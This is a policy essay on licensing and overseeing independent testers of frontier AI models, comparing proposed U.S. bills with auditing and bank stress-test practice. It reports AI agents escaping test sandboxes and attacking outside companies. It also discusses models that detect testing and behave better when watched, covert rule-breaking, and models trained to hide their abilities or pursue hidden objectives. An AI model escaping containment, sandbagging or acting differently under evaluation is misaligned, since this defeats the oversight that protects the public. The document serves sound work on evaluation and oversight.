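| | Licensed IVO | Unlicensed auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer |
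| Who pays it | Not specified, but IVOs must report their funding and revenue | The developer, which may not make payment depend on the result |
| Who can dismiss it | No minimum term and no limit on dismissal | No minimum term and no limit on dismissal |
| What else it may sell | Left to later conflict-of-interest rules | No explicit ban, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
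| Where its staff come from and go | The IVO must check the independence of its staff and leaders, with no set waiting period | The report must name the staff and disclose their conflicts, with no set waiting period |

The bill's explicit ban on paying for a particular result applies only to the auditor, although the IVO has the more important job. The Under Secretary could extend the ban to IVOs by regulation, but that would not help much. In the invented example, the tester earns $2 million whether its report is harsh or mild, but being honest still loses it $8.1 million from later contracts.

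The rule against financial interests also leaves room for dispute. It clearly stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but lawyers would have to settle whether it stops the auditor from selling the developer $27 million of consulting, as Andersen did to Enron. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by listing the banned services.

The bill does give an IVO valuable protection by requiring it to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't keep a finished report from the government by dismissing the IVO. The person who signs the report must also certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. The developer could still press for changes while the IVO was writing the report, or quietly hire someone else afterwards.

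A determined Under Secretary could improve on this without a new law. The bill allows any further rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system. These might set a minimum term, or require a developer to tell the Under Secretary why it dismissed its IVO. Even the duty to explain would make it more embarrassing to dismiss an IVO after a harsh report. The bill also lets the Under Secretary have a finding checked by ordering either the developer to obtain a new assessment or a licensed IVO to prepare one. Officials should prefer to order an IVO, because the government could then choose the second tester.

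Assigning the regular IVO would probably require an amendment, since the bill requires the developer to "retain" one, which ordinarily means choosing and hiring it. Congress could change only that clause, so that the Under Secretary or a board appointed the IVO for a fixed term. The amendment would be short but likely contentious, because developers would lose their main influence over the people who judge them.

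### How testers fund themselves now

Without such rules, testers have written their own. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that organisations assessing frontier AI are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers.

METR has one of the strictest policies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessing the risks of AI models. According to its donation page, it does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it could not remove. It also doesn't sell developers other services for profit, so it does very well on the questions about payment and what else the tester sells.

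But developers still let METR access and use their models for free, and METR can't do its work without that access. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger their access to future models, since developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms. METR would lose no fees over a harsh report, but the developer might not invite it back. A legal right of access would solve this problem, because the developer could no longer shut out a tester it disliked.

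AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after seven years as a policy researcher at OpenAI, has a looser rule on donations than METR. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 and that its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives. Brundage sees these donors as people who know the companies' problems and want more accountability. That is plausible, but many AI employees also own shares in their employers. The looser rule is less of a problem for AVERI than it would be for METR, because AVERI works on standards for audits and does not carry them out. Who paid for its standards would matter more if they became official.

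Donors outside the companies can have interests too. AVERI's donors include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed IVOs; the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that uses audits in its business; and Coefficient Giving, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. None of this shows that anyone has influenced AVERI's work, but a licensing authority should ask any tester funded by donations for its donors' names and their holdings in AI companies.

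Philanthropy would also struggle to pay for compulsory testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised non-profits and government institutes that assess frontier AI, and testing every large developer continuously would take many more. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, businesses that use AI in sensitive work, and insurers, who would have their own money at risk. They recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat trial is one of the few studies they could cite. Their caution about payment is reasonable, but a government need not wait for more research before taking away a developer's power to dismiss its tester.

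#### Where testers' staff come from and go

Staff are the hardest part of independence to regulate. METR wants people who understand the newest safety research well enough to challenge a developer's arguments. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, says in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that this means competing with developers for the same people. An engineer at a non-profit tester therefore has the same motive to be lenient as a government examiner who hopes to join a developer. An engineer who has just left a developer may go easy on old friends or be too hard on a company that treated them badly.

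Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves between testers and developers, in both directions. A long ban on working for any developer could backfire, since few people with these skills would become testers if it meant giving up the best-paid jobs in their field for years. A narrower rule would deter fewer of them. It might make a tester's employee wait a year before joining a developer whose models they had assessed, with the tester or a public fund paying part of their salary meanwhile, but let them join any other developer at once. Employees would still have some temptation to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency might please other developers too. But the rule would stop an engineer from negotiating a job with a company in the same month as deciding whether its model was safe.

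## Competence, access and checks on the testers' work

A tester that no developer can fire may still be bad at testing. In the office-network test, a careless team could give the model faulty hacking software and then truthfully report that it failed fifty times. A licence therefore has to cover a tester's competence as well as its independence.

### What a tester would need

#### Skilled staff

Companies that buy AI tests already struggle to find competent testers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which draws on industry interviews, quotes Shea Brown, head of the auditing firm BABL AI. He says clients cannot tell from outside whether a firm can do the work. Staff may have impressive online profiles without ever having run a serious test, so large companies tend to call one of a handful of well-known names.

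A licensing authority could better assess applicants by asking for complete records of their earlier tests, including the instructions they gave the model and their failed attempts. It could also license testers for particular dangers. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. Under such a system, a group of virologists could assess biological risks without having to employ experts in hacking.

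#### Computing power

A model that works on a problem for longer often gets further. In 2026 researchers at UK AISI published tests of models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. A tester limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated what a criminal could do by running the same model for longer.

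The licence should require applicants to have enough computing power for the tests they plan, or a firm promise of it from the developer or a public fund.

#### Clearances and model weights

Some staff would need security clearances to use the government's classified cyber benchmark or to design tests around secret knowledge of weapons. But the United States normally clears only its own citizens, and the process can take months. A law requiring clearances for all staff would exclude many foreign specialists whose work involves no secrets.

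A tester's computers need protection too, especially if they hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Few small testers could afford the necessary security, but most don't need to hold the weights. They can work on the developer's premises or through a connection to its computers. The licence could set security rules according to what a tester stores.

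The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require applicants to provide information about their methods and staff. Its licensing provisions don't mention computing power, security clearances, the protection of model weights or the safety of the tests. The Under Secretary could add requirements on all of these by regulation, and the accidents of 2026 are a good reason to start with test safety.

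### Keeping a test contained

Testers usually run dangerous tests in a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to have no way out. OpenAI's agents escaped from one before breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody noticed at the time.

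Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield use these accidents to argue for licensed outside testers, since the public learned of the accidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a good argument for independent scrutiny, but outsiders can cause accidents too. The faulty connection was a contractor's mistake, and in UK AISI's own tests that July, models with internet access also acted against third parties. A law that required more outside testing without setting containment rules could cause more of these accidents.

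Several conditions would have made them less likely or shorter:

- The test environment has no outside connection unless the plan calls for one, and someone who did not build it checks this before the first attempt.
- The environment contains only invented companies, accounts and passwords.
- A person with the power to stop the test watches it while it runs, with automatic alarms for any traffic leaving the environment.
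- The tester reviews the logs within days of each test.
- The tester reports any escape to the authority and to the victims by a fixed deadline.

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a frontier model, within 72 hours. It sets no matching deadline for a tester who loses control of a model during a test, so the Under Secretary would have to write that deadline into the licence.

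Testing a model in a sealed network is less realistic because the model cannot look up a manual or download a program, as a criminal's model could. Testers can reduce the difference by storing copies of useful websites and software inside the network. They should need special permission to use a live internet connection, because an accident could harm people who never agreed to take part.

### What each level of access allows

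The same tester can reach very different conclusions depending on what the developer lets it see. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", based on the depth of the tester's access and the length of the work. Their cost estimates for these levels are loose.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the tester can conclude | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
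| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; safety records; interviews with staff | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its rules in the cases examined | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
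| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, visits at short notice | The company kept to the rules even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At level 1, the tester largely has to take the developer's word, for example that the version under test is the one it will release. At level 2, the tester can record a statistical signature of the model's answers and compare it with that of the product customers use.

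A correct report on one model can also mislead people about the company, and Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. A developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a riskier internal tool that nobody examined. The developer may loosen a filter or connect the model to new software a month after the test. Its public service may be secure while a thief can reach the weights through a research computer. The tester should therefore state which systems and settings a conclusion covers, and withdraw the conclusion when those systems or settings change.

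Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible, but guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Money is not the main obstacle to level 2. A developer that counts as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and $1 million is 0.01 per cent of $10 billion.

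#### The bill's rules on access

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Any security measures it imposes must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to $1 million a day, and a court can order it to comply.

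These provisions would probably support an assessment at level 2, and a bold IVO could use them to ask for much of level 3. The unlicensed auditor who checks compliance has a similar right, but the developer may forbid that auditor from copying documents or taking notes.

Lawyers could argue for months about what access is reasonably necessary. Suppose an IVO asks for a version of the model without safeguards and the developer offers only the public version. The IVO can record the refusal, but readers may notice only that the model passed. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for assessments that limit an IVO's conclusions to what its access supports. An IVO without access to the version without safeguards could then say that the safeguards had withstood its attacks, but not that the model itself lacked the ability being tested.

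### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester with good access runs the office-network test 60 times, and the model fails every time. If each attempt is independent and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. A model with a higher rate would produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty. But a criminal who made 100 attempts with a model that succeeded 4.9% of the time would get in about five times on average.

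If every attempt fails, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. To bring it down to one in a thousand, the tester would need about 3,000 failed attempts. At $100 each, these would cost $300,000, as much as a whole assessment at the bottom of the level 1 range.

Measuring partial progress can give the tester more information for less money. In the best attempt in the UK AISI study, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps. A report that counted only complete break-ins would have listed this attempt as a failure, the same as one that stopped at the first step.

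The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester used the same badly written instructions all 60 times, the results might be weak evidence of what the model could do with better ones, and more attempts with the same instructions would not fix that.

### Models that perform below their ability

Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". It can involve a larger computing budget, clearer instructions, better software tools, several copies of the model working together, or extra training. A tester can never be sure of having found the best combination. Requiring the developer to hand over its own best instructions, tools and scores would be one useful safeguard. If the developer's engineers got the model into the office network in 12% of attempts and the tester managed none, the tester would know that its method was flawed.

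More troublingly, the model may detect that it is being tested. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had trained models not to break rules covertly. In their tests, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 did so fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under test, and the researchers found that this awareness made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

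By February 2026, Apollo had examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but had given no formal assessment. The model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without substantial further experiments. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence can similarly decline to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer of opinion. A licensing law should let testers do the same, and should not let the developer count the result as a pass.

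More realistic tests would help, such as tests built from records of real work with names removed. Deeper access to the model can also help. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers weakened patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. An outsider who could only send questions and read answers could not have made that comparison.

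### Bank stress tests and the case for secrecy

Bank regulators have long had to deal with banks that prepare for a test, and the Federal Reserve recently changed how much it tells them in advance. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) traces American stress tests to 2009, when the government needed to restore confidence in the banks. The tests became annual in 2011.

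#### How the test works

The Federal Reserve devises a hypothetical severe recession, which for 2026 had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by about 30%. Each bank supplies detailed data on its loans and investments. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate what the bank would earn and lose in that recession, and how far its capital ratio would fall.

The result normally helps set how much capital the bank must hold. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 9% in the test, it needs a buffer of about 3 percentage points above the basic minimum of 4.5%. The exact buffer also depends on the bank's planned dividends, and the largest banks must hold more capital for other reasons.

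For years, the Federal Reserve published the scenario only after the date of its snapshot of the banks' books, and it kept important details of its models secret. Suppose a bank knew in November that the next scenario would be especially hard on office buildings. It could sell some of its office loans in December, pass the test, and buy similar loans in January. If a bank knew that a model underestimated the losses on one kind of car loan, it could keep making more of those loans and hold less capital than it needed. If every bank did this, they would all be exposed to the same mistake.

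#### Why the banks objected

Banks complained that their capital requirements could jump from year to year because of changes in a scenario or model that they could not examine. A large bank might need billions of dollars more capital even though it did not think it had become riskier. In December 2024 several banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it had to let the public comment on the models and scenarios, as American agencies generally must when they make binding rules. The day before, the Federal Reserve had announced that it would change its stress test.

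In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its stress test models, its scenario design, and the scenarios for 2026. Barr, a board member and former head of supervision, opposed the package. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that the package would let banks game the test and turn it into an "ossified exercise" that gave false comfort.

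In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) settled that year's stress-test scenarios and froze the banks' existing buffers until 2027, so that it could first consider comments on the models. That year's results therefore couldn't change the capital requirements of the 32 banks tested. American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* reported that the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, the smallest fall since the test was reformed in 2020. The scenario and the models also differ from year to year, so the small fall doesn't show that the banks had prepared.

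*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September. Barr voted against them. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results. A bank whose ratio fell by 3 points one year and 5 the next would get a buffer based on 4. The Federal Reserve estimates that the changes will roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total, according to TNOnline's Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

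An earlier test supports his worry about stagnation. From 2002 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two American mortgage companies, used a stress test whose workings it had published as a regulation. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that the model assumed too small a fall in house prices. The test badly underestimated the companies' losses, and the government had to take control of both in 2008. A regulator that must consult the public before every change has a reason to make fewer changes, though publication alone did not cause these failures.

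#### Secret tests for AI

A developer wants its model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test. If it knew the 300 questions in a biology test, it could train the model to refuse those questions or forget the answers while leaving closely related knowledge intact. The model would look harmless on the test but could still help someone who asked slightly different questions. In a test of safeguards, a developer that knew which requests the tester planned to send could adjust its filter to catch exactly those.

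The authority should therefore keep the questions secret and replace some of them regularly. It can publish the subjects, the scoring method and the passing mark, so that developers would know what they have to achieve but not how to fake it. Public consultation on each new test would be too slow when models change within weeks.

Developers would have the same complaint as the banks, and a stronger one if a secret test could delay a product. They need a way to find out whether a bad result came from a faulty question. After the test, the authority could show the relevant questions to a few of the developer's staff, let an independent panel hear any objection, and then retire those questions. Replacing them would be expensive, since good questions take experts a long time to write, but companies would not have to accept a result that nobody outside the tester could challenge.

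Secrecy also depends on where the model runs. When a tester sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can usually record them. Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments in which the developer cannot watch the test and the tester cannot steal the model. They report that Anthropic and UK AISI tried PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, on chips with protected areas for private data. Until such systems are common, contracts and access records can discourage developers from looking, but they offer weaker protection.

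### How a licensor could check the testers

The licensor has to find out whether licensed testers still do good work. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular checks of competence, public registers, peer review, and publishing the results of disciplinary cases. These methods differ greatly in how well they would expose a bad test.

#### Back-checks

Back-checks like those in Gujarat can work in AI only if the developer keeps a frozen copy of the tested model, with its filters and settings, for the second team to test. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a different result came from a careless tester or from an update. The FRONTIER Act makes developers and IVOs keep reports and supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to keep the model itself.

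The licensor also has to allow for luck. Suppose the first team saw no successes in 60 attempts and the second saw four. If both teams did the same work equally well, the second team would get all four successes about 6% of the time, so this result alone would not prove that the first was careless. A split of ten to none would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so luck would be a poor explanation. Even then, the licensor should compare the two teams' instructions and tools before punishing anyone, because the second team may simply have found a better method.

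#### Trial models

A licensor could also check testers' work by giving them a model whose abilities the licensor already knows. Examiners check medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them blood samples whose contents only the examiners know.

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth failed. That team could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, so the trial measured the value of access at least as much as the teams' skill.

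UK AISI ran a harder trial that December. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

A licensor could adapt these trials by training some models to conceal a harmless skill, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle. The licensor would need more than a few models. A tester guessing at random whether each of ten models was hiding something would still get at least eight right about 5% of the time. The passing mark should also reflect what the best testers can currently do, because the UK result shows that even experts fail some versions of the task.

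Trial models work best when testers don't know they are being examined, since almost anyone would take extra care if they knew. A cooperative developer could occasionally replace the real model with a trial one for a few days of an ordinary assessment.

#### Peer review

In peer review, one tester examines another's files and methods. It is cheap and can spread good techniques, but firms that expect to be reviewed by one another have a reason to be lenient, and its record in accounting is poor. Big American audit firms reviewed one another before 2002. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Arthur Andersen published its latest peer review, in which its competitor Deloitte had found Andersen's quality controls sound.

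If there are only a few AI testers, who may also work together as subcontractors, they would be more tempted to go easy on each other in peer reviews. Peer review could still help testers improve, but decisions to suspend or revoke a licence should depend on back-checks and trial models.

### Whether only developers can test these models

One objection to outside testing is that only people able to build a frontier model understand it well enough to test it. Few people have that ability, and most of them work for the developers. On this view, licensed testers would be either incompetent or former colleagues of the people they assess.

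People who have trained large models will be better at some of the work, such as finding hidden abilities, interpreting a model's internals, or noticing that a training record looks wrong. These skills matter most at the higher assurance levels. Other work does not require that experience. A virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, a professional hacker can judge an attack on a network, and an auditor can check whether a company switched on the filter it promised. METR has never built a frontier model, yet it found that Anthropic's risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

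Freedman and Hadfield argue that the field lacks a system that pays for independent work. They say the missing piece "isn't technical talent", and point to METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms. Fathom's own interviews, however, support Desai's point that few people understand both auditing and the ways AI fails. The skills exist outside the developers, but many of the people who have them have never worked together on a frontier model.

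The shortage of specialists looks manageable for modest assessments. If six developers each needed 20 testers year-round, testing would occupy 120 people. Repeating a fifth of the work to check it would take about 24 more, for a total of 144. That is a large share of the few hundred specialists Brundage and colleagues count, though cybersecurity and audit firms could supply some of the staff. If deeper assessments needed 60 testers per developer, the total including repeated work would be 432, probably more than the field could provide without hiring heavily from the developers.

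A government could start by requiring assessments of the largest developers and the most serious dangers, and demand deeper assessments as the number of testers grew. It could pay for training places and let new teams work under experienced ones before they got their own licences. Lowering the standard for a licence would increase the number of testers faster, but the authority would then license people who might not notice a dangerous model.

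## What follows from a bad result, and who is liable

A competent and independent tester can discover that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to act on the finding. The mildest response is to publish the result and let customers and investors decide whether to keep dealing with the developer. An official could also order the developer to fix the problem by a deadline, even while customers keep using the model. Blocking release would keep the model from customers until the developer had fixed it. Withdrawal takes a model away from people who already use it, but works only for copies the developer controls.

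A government can have any of these powers without the others. It also needs rules about when to use them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of powers but used them late.

### Steps that a falling number triggers

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and many of them went on to lose more money. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", a series of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. This simplified version leaves out some of the ratios and steps:

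| Bank's category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on dividends and growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
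| Critically undercapitalised | Measured differently: equity of 2% or less of all assets | The regulator normally takes the bank over within 90 days |

The regulator has some choice over the details but must act. The results have been mixed. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office concluded that these steps had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank's other problems have become serious. The steps were never triggered at Silicon Valley Bank, which counted as well capitalised until it failed. The rules had let it leave most of the losses on its bonds out of its capital.

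An AI law could use capability thresholds in a similar way. It could set separate thresholds for each kind of danger and let the worst result decide what happened, so it would not need a single number for danger. If a model was harmless in biology but broke into the imitation office network in 60% of attempts, the second result would count, because averaging the two would hide the problem.

For cyberattacks, the first step might apply when a model without its safeguards succeeded in more than 10% of attempts. A second tester would then have to repeat the test within two weeks. If the testers could also get past the safeguards in under 40 hours of work, the developer would have a week to submit a repair plan and could not offer the model to new customers in the meantime. If the repair failed, the developer would have to withhold the model altogether. These figures are invented, and whoever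 set the real ones would have much less experience than bank regulators had in 1991.

The later steps depend on safeguards because a developer can't easily make a model less capable. A bank in trouble can recover by raising capital, while an AI developer would have to build a better filter or restrict who can use the model.

The weakness of any such system is that a low score triggers nothing, even if the tester got it by giving the model bad tools. Bank law partly remedies this by letting a regulator that finds a bank's practices unsafe treat the bank as if it were one category lower. An AI supervisor could have a similar power. The law could also attach automatic steps to events that don't depend on measuring danger, such as a developer refusing access or missing a repair deadline. A rule like that might have hurried Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who were still drafting an agreement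 when the bank failed.

### A dangerous finding twenty days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 21 June. On 1 June, a tester finds that, with its safeguards removed, the model breaks into a simulated office network in 30 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the previous model. A patient user can also persuade the new model to bypass its filter.

#### Under the FRONTIER Act

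Assume that the developer is large enough to need a licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, and that the IVO sends its report on the day of the finding. If everyone then takes the full time allowed, the dates are:

- **1 June:** the developer and the Under Secretary receive the report.
- **15 June:** the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
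- **21 June:** the developer releases the model.
- **22 June:** the IVO gives its opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate.
- **1 July:** the developer sends its own report to the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary of the IVO's findings.

The government has known about the danger since 1 June, but nothing in this timetable delays the release, which comes a day before the IVO has to say whether the repairs are good enough.

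The bill has a faster timetable for new findings that overturn an earlier assessment. The IVO must report within seven days of reaching its conclusion, the developer must reply within seven more, and the IVO must give its opinion within another seven. If the IVO reports at once, its opinion is due by 15 June, in time for officials to read it before the release. But if it takes all seven days to report, the opinion is again due on 22 June.

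The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to reply, but the bill doesn't clearly oblige it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. On 19 November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed to change this with revisions that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She had not yet published the full text.

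Under the original bill, the developer's own safety framework may be a stronger constraint. A large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce this. If the developer had promised in its framework to hold back any model that succeeded in more than half of its attempts, the release on 21 June would be illegal. However, the developer could loosen the promise on 20 June, release the model the next day, and wait until 20 July to publish its reasons. The Under Secretary could try to prevent this when writing the minimum requirements for frameworks.

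#### If catastrophe is imminent

The government can act faster if the IVO decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, here by 4 June. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that stops the release, and can restrict further development or use by the developer's own staff. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.

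Suppose the Secretary serves the order on 5 June. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on 15 July. The provisional order expires on 20 July, after 45 days, so the Secretary has five days to replace it with a final one. A Secretary who missed that date could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

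A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. A developer that defies a provisional or final order risks a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. The developer can challenge a final order in court but normally can't challenge a provisional one. That limit matters a lot to a company that could lose its lead over a rival in six weeks.

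These are strong powers, but the finding on 1 June might not be enough for the Secretary to use them. The risk must be "present or impending", and a single incident must be able to cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. A model that helped a thousand criminals steal $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage without any one theft coming near the threshold. The Secretary would have to show that the same skill could also enable a single attack large enough to meet it.

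The bill would also make these orders the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another improvised intervention like the one against Fable and Mythos, but a determined administration could still use export controls and cite another concern, such as espionage.

#### Under the standards body that Hassabis proposes

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer might share its model on 22 May, the full 30 days before release. The standards body could report the danger on 1 June and ask for a delay, but the developer could refuse and release the model on 21 June. Hassabis expects developers to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities that appear after release. That would help fix a filter, but not a model that people had already downloaded.

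In the compulsory stage, the developer could not release the model in the United States until the model passed. Hassabis doesn't say how soon the body would have to test a repaired model, or who would hear an appeal. In the meantime, the developer could release the model abroad. If it published the weights there, Americans could download them, so a ban limited to the American market would do little.

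#### Under an agency able to block release

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review AI models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the agency access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

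If the review began on 22 May, the first 30 days would end on the planned release date. An extension would move the deadline to 21 July. If the NSA hadn't finished by then, the bill would let the developer release the model.

Allowing a developer to release a model when the agency misses its deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means a model could be released only because the agency was short of staff. Three developers submitting models in the same week could unintentionally overwhelm the reviewers. The law could keep this rule for ordinary models but require a signed decision for any model that a tester has already reported as dangerous.

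Gottheimer accepts that outside testers can help developers but thinks the testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government's review. They would still be useful in this example because the NSA would already have a finding to investigate on 1 June.

| | Who could stop the release on 21 June? | What happens if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | The release goes ahead |
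| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Only the developer | The release goes ahead |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | The standards body, by not passing the model | No release in the United States |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, by recommending repairs or extending its review | The release goes ahead once the deadline has passed |

Other plans would also let the government block or shut down models. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants to require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. Under her plan, according to Broadband Breakfast, the government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could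 order emergency shutdowns.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the developer 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. In the worked case, customers might therefore use the model for ten days before they could read either. They might learn something earlier from the report that a developer must publish at release, but the developer writes that report itself.

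The developer also makes the redactions. It may remove trade secrets, personal information, details of its security and safeguards, and anything that would endanger the public or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. If an official thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the full report. Journalists could not get the government's copy through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

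The Secretary must publish final emergency orders but need not publish provisional ones. The public might therefore not learn for several weeks that the government had stopped a model, although Congress would have to be told within three days.

Secrecy encourages employees to speak frankly, as it does at banks, and keeps criminals from learning about a weakness. Criminals could exploit it even after the developer fixed it if other companies' models had the same weakness. A developer could also lose customers over a false alarm before anyone had a chance to repeat the test.

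But a hospital choosing a model has good reason to want to know if a tester found a serious flaw in it. So do other developers, whose models may have the same flaw. If everything stays secret, the public also can't tell whether officials ignored a warning. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the public could tell only because the Federal Reserve published the supervisors' records.

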